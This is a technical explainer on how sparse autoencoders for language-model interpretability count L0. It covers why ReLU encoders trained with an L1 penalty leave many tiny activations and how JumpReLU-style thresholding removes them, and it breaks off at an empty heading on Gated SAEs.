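# Counting near-zero activations when measuring sparse autoencoder L0

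## What L0 measures and how it is used to compare sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute, train SAEs mostly on language models. Their usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of directions used per input. Papers that propose a new kind of SAE typically put L0 on the horizontal axis of their main plot.

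A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret. The working assumption is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activation vectors, nearly at right angles to one another. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds this assumption into its test data. A model can hold far more of these directions than it has dimensions if they overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Every entry then mixes contributions from many concepts. But only a few concepts are present at any one token, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find a large dictionary of directions from which a handful can rebuild any given activation.

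### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

Write x for the activation vector and n for its number of entries. The SAE has M hidden units, or latents, with M much larger than n; Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used about 131,000 latents on the larger Gemma 2 9B. The encoder first computes one number per latent, the pre-activation:

π(x) = W_enc x + b_enc

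Here W_enc is a matrix with M rows and n columns, and b_enc is a list of M constants, the encoder biases. An activation function then turns pre-activations into activations. In the original design this function is ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero:

f(x) = ReLU(π(x)), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The decoder multiplies each latent's activation f_i by that latent's direction d_i and adds everything up:

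x̂ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_M d_M + b_dec

The vector x̂ is the reconstruction of x, the directions d_i are the columns of the decoder matrix W_dec, and b_dec is a constant offset with n entries. Some versions, including the baseline in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), also subtract b_dec from x before encoding, which doesn't change how L0 is counted.

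Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following loss small on average over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|f_1| + |f_2| + … + |f_M|)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The bracketed term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latent activations. With ReLU, this is just their sum, because none are negative. The coefficient λ determines how much reconstruction error is traded for a smaller sum.

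People want to keep the number of active latents low, but gradient descent can't minimize that number directly because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Changing an activation from 2.0 to 1.9, for example, leaves the number unchanged. The L1 penalty is used instead because it does have a slope. However, it penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of units. As Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, scaling the encoder down and the decoder up to match shrinks the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Training code therefore has to fix the units, either by holding every direction d_i at length 1 or by weighting each activation by the length of its direction.

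### Strict L0

The standard count is

strict L0 = E[#{i : f_i(x) > 0}]

where # stands for the number of latents that meet the condition and E for the average over tokens. Nothing about an activation enters except whether it is above zero. Take an SAE with three latents whose activations on some token are 10, 0 and 0.001. The L1 sum is 10.001 and the count is 2. Set the 0.001 to zero and the L1 sum falls by one part in ten thousand, while the count halves.

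The name comes from the Lp norms, a family of measures of a vector's size. The Lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. Setting p = 2 gives ordinary length, and p = 1 gives the sum in the penalty above. Without the root, the total approaches the number of non-zero entries as p shrinks towards zero, because each non-zero entry's contribution approaches 1, whatever its size, and zeros contribute nothing. This is why the count is called the "L0 norm", although it isn't a norm, because doubling a vector must double its norm but doesn't change how many entries are non-zero.

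Strict L0 does not depend on scale, which is useful in practice. Shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors d_i to compensate lowers an L1 penalty but leaves L0 unchanged, so L0 can be compared between SAEs that use different conventions for the length of d_i. Because scale is ignored, an activation of 0.001 also counts as much as an activation of 10. Discounting small activations would require choosing a scale to judge them against, a choice that strict L0 avoids.

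### Fidelity

The vertical axis of the usual plot shows fidelity, or how well x̂ replaces x. The four common measures of fidelity fall into two pairs.

Mean squared error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over tokens. Its size depends on how large the activations are at a given layer, so researchers often divide it by the error of a trivial predictor that outputs the average activation every time:

fraction of variance unexplained = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

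with x̄ for the average activation. Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than guessing the average. Gao and colleagues report the same ratio as normalised MSE. One minus the ratio is the explained variance.

Squared error weighs all directions alike, whether or not the language model relies on them. The other pair of measures therefore runs the model. The evaluator lets it process text, swaps x for x̂ at the layer in question, and records the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The rise in cross-entropy over the unmodified model is the damage done by the SAE. Loss recovered puts this damage on a scale. In the form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use, it is

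loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

where H_orig is the cross-entropy of the intact model, H_SAE the cross-entropy with the reconstruction in place, and H_0 the cross-entropy after replacing x with zeros. A perfect SAE scores 1 and an SAE no better than zeros scores 0.

Loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is. Zeroing the residual stream severely damages a language model's predictions, so H_0 is very high and even a poor reconstruction closes most of the gap. The 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the loss by this formula. By the measure they prefer, GPT-4 running on the same SAE's reconstructions performs only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

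The percentage depends heavily on the baseline, as SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small open language model, show. They are listed in the README of dictionary_learning, an SAE training library by Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller that is mirrored on Ecosyste.ms. One SAE on an attention output raises cross-entropy by 0.01, and one on the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to) raises it by 0.58, yet both recover 95%. The formula implies that zeroing the attention output raises cross-entropy by only about 0.2, while zeroing the residual stream raises it by nearly 12. The raw rise in cross-entropy is safer to compare, at least between SAEs on the same layer of the same model.

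### How to read a frontier plot

An SAE with more active latents generally reconstructs better, so the L0 and fidelity of a single SAE are little evidence of whether its design is good. Researchers therefore train a series of SAEs at different sparsity levels. For ReLU SAEs, they vary the L1 coefficient λ, where a larger λ gives a lower L0 and a worse reconstruction. For TopK SAEs, whose encoder keeps only the k largest pre-activations, they vary k. For JumpReLU SAEs, which replace ReLU's cut at zero with a learned threshold, they vary the coefficient of a different penalty. They plot each SAE as one point, with L0 on the x-axis and fidelity on the y-axis, and the curve through one architecture's points is its sparsity–fidelity frontier.

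Rajamanoharan and colleagues drew such curves for three layers of Gemma 2 9B at a fixed dictionary size, and scored every SAE on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six values of L0 in each series, doubling from 20 to 640. They advise anyone with a new method to train several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200 alongside comparable baselines. Many of their other metrics also vary with sparsity, so an apparent improvement at a single L0 may only reflect a different position on the same curve.

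Researchers compare two architectures "at matched L0" by choosing an L0, such as 80, and checking which architecture's curve shows better fidelity there. They can also choose a fidelity and check which architecture reaches it with fewer active latents.

Matching L0 across SAEs is fiddly. With TopK, one sets k directly. With an L1 penalty, L0 depends on how training goes, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that their penalty-trained SAEs may miss the targets. To compare SAEs at an L0 of exactly 128, Gao and colleagues interpolated between neighbouring SAEs, using logarithmic scales for both axes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until the SAE reaches a target L0. With L0 matched at 25, the *SynthSAEBench* results table published by Decode Research, the organisation behind the SAELens library, lists explained variance of 0.765 for the standard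 L1 design and 0.795 for JumpReLU.

The counting rule determines where an SAE sits on the L0 axis. If 30 of an SAE's 100 active latents contribute almost nothing, strict L0 still places it at 100, where it is compared with SAEs whose 100 active latents all contribute meaningfully. A more lenient count that ignored those 30 would move the point to 70, and the whole curve would look better without any change in the SAEs.

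The counting rule can also affect which SAE is trained. Suppose a controller adjusts the L1 penalty during training to reach a strict L0 of 25, which counts every nonzero activation. If some of those 25 activations are tiny, the controller has to apply a heavier penalty than it would if they were not counted. Recounting without them afterwards changes the measured L0, but it does not produce the SAE that training to a different target would have given.

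Frontier plots have known weaknesses apart from how L0 is counted. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both describe a limiting case in which an SAE with infinitely many latents gives each possible activation its own direction. This SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call the frontier "necessary but not sufficient" for judging SAEs.

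*Sparse but Wrong*, a 2026 conference paper, argues against treating L0 as a free parameter. Its experiments indicate that an SAE mixes correlated concepts within its latents when L0 is too low, and that too high an L0 also leads to mixing, through degenerate solutions. If that is right, L0 has a correct value for a given model and layer, which makes it more important to decide which activations count toward it.

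### How benchmarks and libraries count

Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes SAEBench as the de facto standard evaluation suite. SAEBench's core evaluation measures sparsity on 32,000 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and excludes the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text. In the SAEBench paper, Karvonen and colleagues write only that the L0 norm quantifies sparsity. They don't state a tolerance, the minimum size an activation must exceed to be counted.

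A baseline in the same benchmark supports the literal reading. Principal component analysis (PCA) re-expresses each activation exactly, using as many fixed directions as the activation has entries. Most of the resulting components are usually small, but Karvonen and colleagues report an L0 for PCA approximately equal to the model's full hidden dimension, as expected if every nonzero value is counted. PCA components can be negative, so the rule for PCA must count all nonzero values, not just positive ones. The two rules agree for a ReLU encoder because its outputs are never negative.

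*SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs on artificial activations, for which the experimenter knows every true direction and when it is present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count a latent as firing when f_j > 0. They use this rule to score how well each latent detects its best-matching true feature, and they measure L0 as the average number of active features per sample. True features in this data fire with typical magnitudes between 4 and 5. An output of 0.001 on a sample without the latent's feature still counts as a false positive and lowers the latent's precision as much as an output of 4 would.

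Software documentation defines L0 the same way. Decode Research's SAELens documentation defines it as the "average number of active SAE latents per sample", and the copy of the dictionary_learning README at Ecosyste.ms defines it as the "average number of features active above a random token". In the code of another library, AI Safety Foundation's *L0 norm sparsity metric* calls PyTorch's function for counting non-zero entries and divides the count by the number of activation vectors.

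None of these definitions includes a tolerance. Some research code applies a small cut-off, such as 10⁻⁴, but a published L0, taken as documented, counts every nonzero activation, however small. Other common statistics use the same notion of "active", including the share of latents that never fire and the share that fire on more than a tenth of tokens.

The convention is mostly harmless for encoders with a built-in threshold, but it could matter for the standard L1 design. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders* labels that design a legacy architecture and recommends others, though both SAEBench and *SynthSAEBench* still include it in their comparisons.

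For the attention output of Pythia-70M's first layer, the README gives an L0 of 128 and an L1 of 8. If the L1 figure is the average sum of activations, as the name suggests, the mean active latent has an activation of about 0.06. All 128 latents could be near that value, or eight could be at 0.95 and the other 120 at about 0.003, with the eight making up 95% of the total. Strict L0 is 128 in both cases, so it doesn't show how many of the counted activations are close to zero.

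## Why ReLU encoders trained with an L1 penalty leave many tiny activations

In a ReLU SAE trained with an L1 penalty, many latents activate weakly on tokens where the concept they represent is absent. These false positives arise from overlap between feature directions. The L1 penalty reduces their number but can't eliminate them without weakening correct activations.

### Interference between overlapping directions

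Superposition depends on directions that overlap slightly. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that exponentially more directions fit into a space when they can overlap slightly.

The overlaps have a cost. Suppose an activation vector x is a sum of features, the concepts present at that token, where feature j has strength a_j and direction d_j. Suppose also that the encoder measures feature i by projecting x onto d_i. The pre-activation of latent i is then

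π_i = a_i + Σ_{j≠i} a_j (d_i · d_j) + b_i

The first term is the strength of the latent's own feature. The middle sum is interference from every other feature present, each contributing in proportion to its overlap with d_i. The last term is the encoder bias. When feature i is absent, a_i is zero, so only the interference and the bias remain.

The dot product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, that is 1/48, or about 0.02. If k features are present, each with strength a, their combined interference has a standard deviation of a√(k/n). For 23 features of strength 10, this is 1.0. So each of the thousands of latents whose features are absent receives random interference about a tenth the size of a real activation, and this interference is positive for about half of them.

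ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With no bias, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would therefore have around 8,000 false positives per token. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) make a related point about autoencoders in general in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*. If the data average zero and there is no encoder bias, every hidden unit's average pre-activation is also zero. This limits how rarely the unit can fire, so a sparse code needs a negative bias.

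### Why lowering the bias causes shrinkage

*Jumping Ahead* uses a toy model of one latent to show what the bias can and can't do. The latent's pre-activation is high when the feature is present. When the feature is absent, the pre-activation is low but sometimes positive, and ReLU passes those positive values as false positives. Lowering the bias far enough pushes the feature-absent pre-activations below zero and removes the false positives, but it also makes every true activation too small by the amount the bias was lowered. JumpReLU, the paper's remedy, zeroes values below a separate threshold and leaves larger ones unchanged.

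An earlier paper from the same Google DeepMind team, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), gives a numerical example with a feature that is present half the time. When the feature is absent, the projection onto the latent's direction is interference, modelled as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When it is present, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A ReLU encoder with slope m and bias b outputs m(z − t) for a projection z above the threshold t = −b/m, and zero for anything below it. The threshold t therefore determines whether the latent fires and is also the point from which its strength is measured.

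With t = 0 and m = 1, the strengths are right, but the latent fires on half of the inputs without the feature. Raising t to 1 reduces that to 16%, but also lowers a typical true activation from 2 to 1. Doubling m brings the typical activation back to 2, but a projection of 1.5 then maps to 1 and a projection of 2.5 maps to 3, so the differences between true activations are twice as large as they should be.

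### Why the L1 penalty doesn't give exact zeros

There is an apparent puzzle here, because L1 penalties are popular in statistics precisely for producing exact zeros. Take a single direction of length 1, write z for the projection of x onto it, and choose the activation f ≥ 0 that minimises

(z − f)² + λ|f|

For positive f the slope of this expression is −2(z − f) + λ, which is zero at f = z − λ/2. If z is below λ/2, the expression rises from f = 0 onwards, and the best choice is exactly zero. The solution is therefore

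f = max(0, z − λ/2)

This rule is called soft thresholding. With λ = 1, a projection of 0.4 gives an activation of 0, and a projection of 1 gives 0.5. The second result is an example of shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduce shrinkage with the same example in the Gated SAE paper, where a perfect reconstruction is possible but the L1 penalty makes the total loss lower at half that value.

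With many overlapping directions, the exact solution does even better at avoiding false positives. A latent stays at zero as long as

2 d_i · (x − x̂) ≤ λ

The vector in brackets is the part of x that the other latents haven't yet accounted for. Interference comes from features present in x, and most of it disappears from this remainder once those features' own latents are active.

With 23 features in 2,304 dimensions, the exact solution shrinks each true activation by about λ/2, leaving a residual of roughly λ/2 times the sum of the 23 directions. An unused latent becomes active only if its direction's overlap with that sum exceeds 1. The overlap has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the threshold is ten standard deviations out, and λ cancels from the comparison. At least for data this clean, a very small λ would therefore barely shrink the true activations and still give practically no false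 positives.

An SAE doesn't compute this solution. In classical sparse coding, as Arpit and colleagues note, the optimiser adjusts each sample's own code directly, whereas an autoencoder's code is a fixed function of the input. The SAE's encoder is one matrix, one bias per latent and a ReLU, applied once to x. It can't use the error x − x̂, because x̂ is computed from the encoder's output.

The relation between the two methods is quite close. A standard way to find the exact solution is to start with all activations at zero and repeat the update

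f ← max(0, f + η(2 Dᵀ(x − x̂) − λ))

where D is the matrix of directions and η a small step size. On the first pass f and x̂ are zero (ignoring the decoder's constant offset), so the update reduces to max(0, 2ηDᵀx − ηλ), a linear map with a negative bias followed by ReLU. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives the SAE encoder from a single step of this kind. The second and later passes would remove the interference, and the SAE stops after the first.

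Training can find better encoder weights than Dᵀ, so a learned encoder may beat this first step, but it can't recover every sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues prove this for any encoder made of a linear map and a fixed nonlinearity, when up to K features (K ≥ 2) can be present at once and the model compresses the features into fewer dimensions than there are features. The result holds even where exact recovery is possible in principle. Such an encoder's pre-activations lie on a flat surface with no more dimensions than x has, and the correct codes don't all fit on one. O'Neill and colleagues call the shortfall the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) also treats standard SAEs as a restricted procedure that can miss better sparse codes.

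The theorem covers all possible combinations of K features but does not quantify the gap. It also does not imply that the errors will be small positive activations rather than, for instance, missed features. The L1 penalty better explains why the errors are so often small positive activations.

### What a small activation costs in training

An activation of 0.01 adds only 0.01λ to the training loss, whereas a penalty on L0 with the same coefficient would add λ.

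Lowering the bias b_i by a tiny amount δ reduces latent i's activation by δ on every token where it fires. On each of these tokens, the penalty falls by λδ and the squared error changes by 2δ d_i · (x − x̂). With the other parameters held fixed, the gradient on b_i is zero when d_i · (x − x̂), averaged over the tokens where the latent fires, equals λ/2. This average measures how far the reconstruction falls short along d_i. Whether the latent's firings are mostly true or mostly false matters only through this average, and the loss gives no extra reward for turning an activation of 0.01 into exactly zero.

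A larger λ pushes biases down and removes false positives. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained small SAEs on a toy model that represents 32 artificial features in 8 dimensions. Each feature is present 5% of the time, so an average input contains 1.6 features. At λ = 0.003, the L1-trained SAE had an L0 of 14.7, about nine times the average number of features present. Raising λ to 0.1 reduced L0 to 4.4, but the reconstruction loss rose from 0.0031 to 0.0143. Bal doesn't report how large the surplus activations were, so some of them may come from features split across several latents rather than from interference.

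### A worked example

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, all with the same bias, and 23 features are present, each producing a pre-activation of 10 before the bias. Suppose also that interference on each latent whose feature is absent follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the bias is −2, −3 or −4, the false positives are the latents whose feature is absent but whose interference exceeds 2, 3 or 4, respectively.

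| Bias | False positives per token | Their average size | Size of a true activation | Strict L0 | Share of L1 sum from false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 373 | 0.37 | 8 | 396 | 43% |
| −3 | 22 | 0.28 | 7 | 45 | 4% |
| −4 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 6 | 23.5 | 0.1% |

In the middle row, nearly half of the active latents are false positives, and they make up 4% of the L1 sum. Lowering the bias from −3 to −4 would almost halve strict L0, but it would also reduce every true activation by another 1. If only the true latents reconstruct x, the reconstruction shrinks from 70% to 60% of the length of x, and the squared error rises from 9% to 16% of the squared length of x.

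A longer decoder direction could compensate for the shrinkage caused by a negative encoder bias if a feature's true activations were all equal, though many SAEs fix the length of decoder directions at 1. If the true pre-activations are 5 and 10, a bias of −3 reduces them to 2 and 7, and no single scaling factor restores both.

The false positives also slightly improve the reconstruction. A latent fires falsely because its direction points partly along x, so it adds back some of the length along x that shrinkage removed. In the middle row, the 22 false positives remove about 5% of the squared error left by shrinkage. The error term therefore creates a slight pressure during training to keep them.

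A false positive of 0.28 is tiny next to a true activation of 7 but far larger than 0.001. With a bias of −3, about six of the 22 false positives fall below 0.1 and fewer than one falls below 0.01. An activation under 0.001 occurs on roughly one token in 14. If trained SAEs resemble this model, a cut-off at 10⁻⁴, as in some research code, would barely change the count.

The example depends on several simplifications. Real features vary in strength, and related concepts tend to occur together and may have directions that overlap far more than they would by chance. Interference also varies from token to token. If its distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution, a bias of −4 would leave many more false positives than one every two tokens. Trained SAEs learn a separate bias for each latent, and their encoder weights can cancel some of the interference. However, the expected counts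 don't require the latents to be independent.

The bell shape at least has some support. *Sparse but Wrong* projected activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B onto the decoder directions of several SAEs and found histograms centred on zero, which it calls Gaussian in a loose sense. The histogram was narrow for an SAE with an L0 of 200 and wide for L0s of 10 and 2,000. At an L0 of 750 it was even narrower than at 200, but it had a separate hump at projections above 10. These were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the widths may not carry over to ReLU SAEs.

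### Shrinkage in trained SAEs

Given this trade-off, a heavier penalty should lower an SAE's L0 and increase shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this in the Gated SAE paper by measuring the factor, 1/γ, by which an SAE's reconstructions should be rescaled to minimise squared error. A γ of 1 means no bias, and a γ of 0.8 means the reconstructions are too small by a fifth. For L1-trained ReLU SAEs on the attention output of layer 20 in Gemma 7B, γ was about 0.90 at an L0 of 330, 0.79 at 25 and 0.72 at 11. For Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, γ stayed within 4% of 1 at the same site.

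However, some of their ReLU SAEs on the residual stream and on MLP outputs have a γ well above 1. In the three most extreme cases, fewer than a tenth of the latents ever fired, which suggests that training had gone wrong.

Bal measured shrinkage on individual activations. At an L0 of about 4, he kept the set of active latents fixed and refitted their strengths to reconstruct the input as well as possible. The strengths in the L1-trained SAE rose by 22.5%, which closed 91% of its reconstruction gap. In a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, the strengths changed by 0.05%.

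Stretching the activations afterwards does not solve the problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a ReLU SAE trained on a one-layer language model and learned a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to a Gated SAE remained. They infer that the L1 penalty also leads to worse encoder and decoder directions. Their result is compatible with Bal's, because Bal's correction is more flexible, refitting every activation, and 32 artificial features are an easier case than a real language model.

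Letting training change the activation function tests more directly whether ReLU's shape causes the tiny activations. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) replaced the activation function in trained SAEs with a ratio of two polynomials with trainable coefficients. For ReLU SAEs, the new function started out identical to ReLU. During fine-tuning it developed a smooth jump at the origin, so a latent's activation rises quickly from zero to a substantial value, with little of its range near zero.

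Replacing the ReLU in one Pythia-160m SAE with an L0 of about 122, then fine-tuning, lowered the squared error from 0.0260 to 0.0169. A control fine-tuned the same way but with ReLU kept only reached 0.0254. The rise in the language model's cross-entropy fell from 0.404 to 0.187, compared with 0.358 for the control. Replacing the activation function of a JumpReLU SAE, which already has a jump, lowered the squared error only from 0.0134 to 0.0131. Most of the performance the ReLU SAE lost at this L0 was therefore due to its activation function rather than insufficient training.

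### How large the active latents are

In the limitations section of the 2024 Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that because ReLU SAEs lack a thresholding mechanism, they tend to have many weakly active latents. These latents raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction because their activations are so small. The researchers acknowledge that pruning them might close part of the gap between ReLU and Gated SAEs, but they don't say how many such latents there are.

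The best way to find out would be a histogram of activation sizes on single tokens, but the published numbers are mostly averages. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) lists both L0 and the L1 sum for ReLU SAEs with 131,072 latents, and dividing the second by the first gives the average size of an active latent. For the residual stream of a four-layer model:

| λ | L0 | L1 sum | Average active latent |
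|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 1.44 |

Lowering λ from 10 to 2 adds 73 active latents and raises the L1 sum by 17.8, or 0.24 per added latent. Their true average is probably lower, because a lighter penalty should also enlarge the latents that were already active. So most of the added latents are small compared with the average of 1.44 at λ = 10. The table can't show whether they are false positives, since a lighter penalty also lets latents activate for features that are present but weak.

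Stronger evidence comes from cases Anthropic describes in the same update, where training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 sum by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. If activations had been similar across the active latents, losing almost a third of them should have noticeably changed the L1 sum. The result is hard to explain unless a large part of L0 came from latents with very small activations. Anthropic presents its updates as preliminary and mentions these cases only as a reason for caution when comparing SAEs by L0.

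*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) adds up each latent's activation over many inputs and ranks the latents by their totals. In the median SAE, 3.3% of latents account for half of all activation, and 26.6% account for 90%. The totals were more concentrated in ReLU SAEs than in TopK or JumpReLU ones, and in one ReLU SAE, 2.5% of latents accounted for nearly all activation. But a latent can also have a low total because it fires strongly on only a few tokens, so these figures are consistent with a long tail of weak activations but don't establish it for any single token.

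There is some evidence that the weak activations are spurious. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that activations are larger when the input matches the latent's encoder direction more closely. A small activation therefore probably means the latent hasn't detected anything, and the paper recommends a minimum activation when evaluating latents. Gao and colleagues generated simple token patterns to explain when each latent fires. At a similar L0, the patterns covered over 1.5 times as large a share of firings for TopK SAEs as for ReLU SAEs, with only slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that ReLU SAEs have more spurious activations.

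## How JumpReLU, TopK and related encoders keep tiny activations out

JumpReLU, Gated and TopK encoders determine whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. They set weak pre-activations to zero and pass the rest on at full size. The cut-off determines how small a surviving activation can be. Each design sets it differently, but in all of them it can end up close to zero.

### A flat price for each active latent

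An L1 penalty charges for the size of an activation. Suppose instead that every active latent costs a flat price λ, however large its activation. For a single direction of length 1, with z again for the projection of x onto it, the best activation f ≥ 0 minimises

(z − f)² + λ·[f > 0]

where the square bracket equals 1 if f is above zero and 0 otherwise. Leaving the latent off costs z². Turning it on costs λ, and because size is now free, the best size is f = z, which leaves no error along this direction. For positive z, the latent is worth using only if z² > λ:

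f = z if z > √λ, and f = 0 otherwise

Statisticians call this rule hard thresholding. With λ = 1, it sets a projection of 0.9 to 0 and leaves one of 1.1 unchanged. Soft thresholding, which follows from an L1 penalty, turns the same projections into 0.4 and 0.6.

Hard thresholding doesn't shrink activations, and it leaves a gap because no activation can lie between 0 and √λ. Under soft thresholding, a projection just above λ/2 gives an activation just above zero. But the gap in hard thresholding narrows as the penalty λ gets smaller. When λ is one millionth, hard thresholding keeps any projection above 0.001.

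### JumpReLU

JumpReLU builds hard thresholding into the encoder:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z · H(z − θ)

Here z is a latent's pre-activation, and H is a step function that equals 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Each latent has its own threshold θ_i, which is always positive. With a threshold of 3, a pre-activation of 2.9 becomes 0 and a pre-activation of 5 stays 5.

The function is older than its use in SAEs. Erichson and colleagues named it in 2019, in work on defending neural networks against adversarial attacks. What Rajamanoharan and colleagues added in *Jumping Ahead* was a way to learn the thresholds under a flat price per latent. Their loss is

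loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · #{i : π_i(x) > θ_i}

Like L0 itself, this loss has zero slope with respect to θ_i on almost every token, but its average over all tokens changes smoothly. If θ_i rises by a small amount δ, the latent switches off on the tokens whose pre-activation lay between θ_i and θ_i + δ. Their share of all tokens is p_i(θ_i)·δ, where p_i is the probability density of the latent's pre-activation. Each of these tokens saves the price λ and loses whatever the latent contributed to the reconstruction. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

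∂E[loss]/∂θ_i = (E[I_i | π_i = θ_i] − λ) · p_i(θ_i), where I_i = 2θ_i d_i · (x − x̂)

The quantity I_i is the rise in squared error when the latent switches off at its threshold. (This is exact only if x̂ includes half of the latent's contribution.) Training lowers θ_i if the latent reduces the error at the threshold by more than λ on average, and raises θ_i if the reduction is smaller. For a single direction of length 1, I_i equals θ_i², so the threshold settles at √λ, as in hard thresholding.

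The formula also shows how interference affects the threshold when there are many directions. Suppose a pre-activation reaches θ only through interference, and the other latents have already reconstructed x perfectly. Switching this latent on adds an error of θ², so I_i is −θ². If a share q of the pre-activations at the threshold are genuine, with no other latent covering the feature, and the rest are such interference, the average of I_i is (2q − 1)θ². The threshold settles where this average equals λ, which requires q to be above one half, so a pre-activation at the threshold is more likely to be genuine than spurious. Real cases are less clean, but the direction of the pressure differs from L1 training, where shrinkage leaves an error along x that false positives help reduce.

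To estimate the slope from a batch of tokens, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the derivative of each step with a narrow rectangle. When a pre-activation lies within ε/2 of the threshold, they set the derivative of H(z − θ) with respect to θ to −1/ε and that of JumpReLU to −θ/ε. Outside this window, both are zero. A substitute derivative like this is called a straight-through estimator. Averaging it over the batch gives a standard statistical estimate of the formula above, with the share of pre-activations inside the window in place of the density p_i.

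A narrow window gives noisy estimates because it catches few pre-activations, while a wide one includes pre-activations too far from the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose ε = 0.001, with batches of 4,096 tokens and inputs scaled to a mean squared length of 1. Other window shapes, including triangular and Gaussian, worked about as well.

The encoder and decoder weights receive gradients only from the squared error. The sparsity penalty updates only the thresholds, so the loss does not reward shrinking an activation that stays on.

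The JumpReLU encoder doesn't prevent its thresholds from being close to zero. Each threshold starts at 0.001, a thousandth of the typical length of x, and has to grow during training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the threshold's logarithm, which keeps the threshold positive, but they warn that it can still fall below 0.0005, half the width of the window used to estimate its gradient. The window would then include negative pre-activations and bias the gradient, so their code applies a ReLU to the pre-activations first.

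They also tried a penalty that pushes L0 toward a chosen target, λ(L0(x)/L0_target − 1)², where L0(x) is the number of active latents on a token. As written, when a token has fewer active latents than the target, activating another lowers the penalty, however small its activation. The penalty could therefore encourage tiny activations on simple tokens. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way had about the same fidelity at a given L0 as SAEs trained with a fixed penalty per active latent.

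### Anthropic's training recipe

Some users of the original recipe have found it slow, with L0 barely moving for the first billion tokens or so. In January 2025, Anthropic published a different recipe for JumpReLU SAEs, which replaces the flat price with

λ_S · Σ tanh(4 f_i ‖d_i‖)

The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The product f_i‖d_i‖ is the length of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. A contribution of length 0.1 receives 38% of the maximum penalty, one of 0.5 receives 96%, and anything above 1 receives nearly all of it. The penalty is nearly the same for most active latents, but it is lower for very small activations.

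Anthropic scales its inputs to an average length of √n, where n is the number of entries. An input's projection onto a random direction is then typically about 1 in size, which makes the other settings easier to interpret. Thresholds start at about 1.1 and the window width is 2, so at first any pre-activation between about 0.1 and 2.1 influences the threshold. For inputs with 2,304 entries, the starting threshold is about 2.3% of the input's length, compared with 0.1% in the original recipe. Relative to the input's length, the window is about 40 times as wide as in the original recipe, so many more tokens contribute to each update.

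The single-direction rule gives a rough estimate of the final thresholds. At λ_S = 20, which Anthropic calls a reasonable default, a latent with a direction of length 1 is worth using when its activation is above √20, or about 4.5. That is about 4.5 times the typical random projection, so interference that large should be rare.

Anthropic also lets the penalty's gradient reach every parameter, not just the thresholds. This could bring back shrinkage, but tanh is nearly flat except at small activations. In the single-direction case with λ_S = 20, an activation of 1.1 would shrink by only about 0.02, and larger ones by less.

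Anthropic starts training with a dense code by setting the encoder biases so that roughly 10,000 latents fire on each input, then raises λ_S steadily from zero over the whole run. A second, much weaker penalty lowers the thresholds of latents that don't fire, which Anthropic found extremely helpful against latents that never activate. Anthropic describes this as a working setup and says it hasn't extensively tested the individual choices.

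### Gated SAEs

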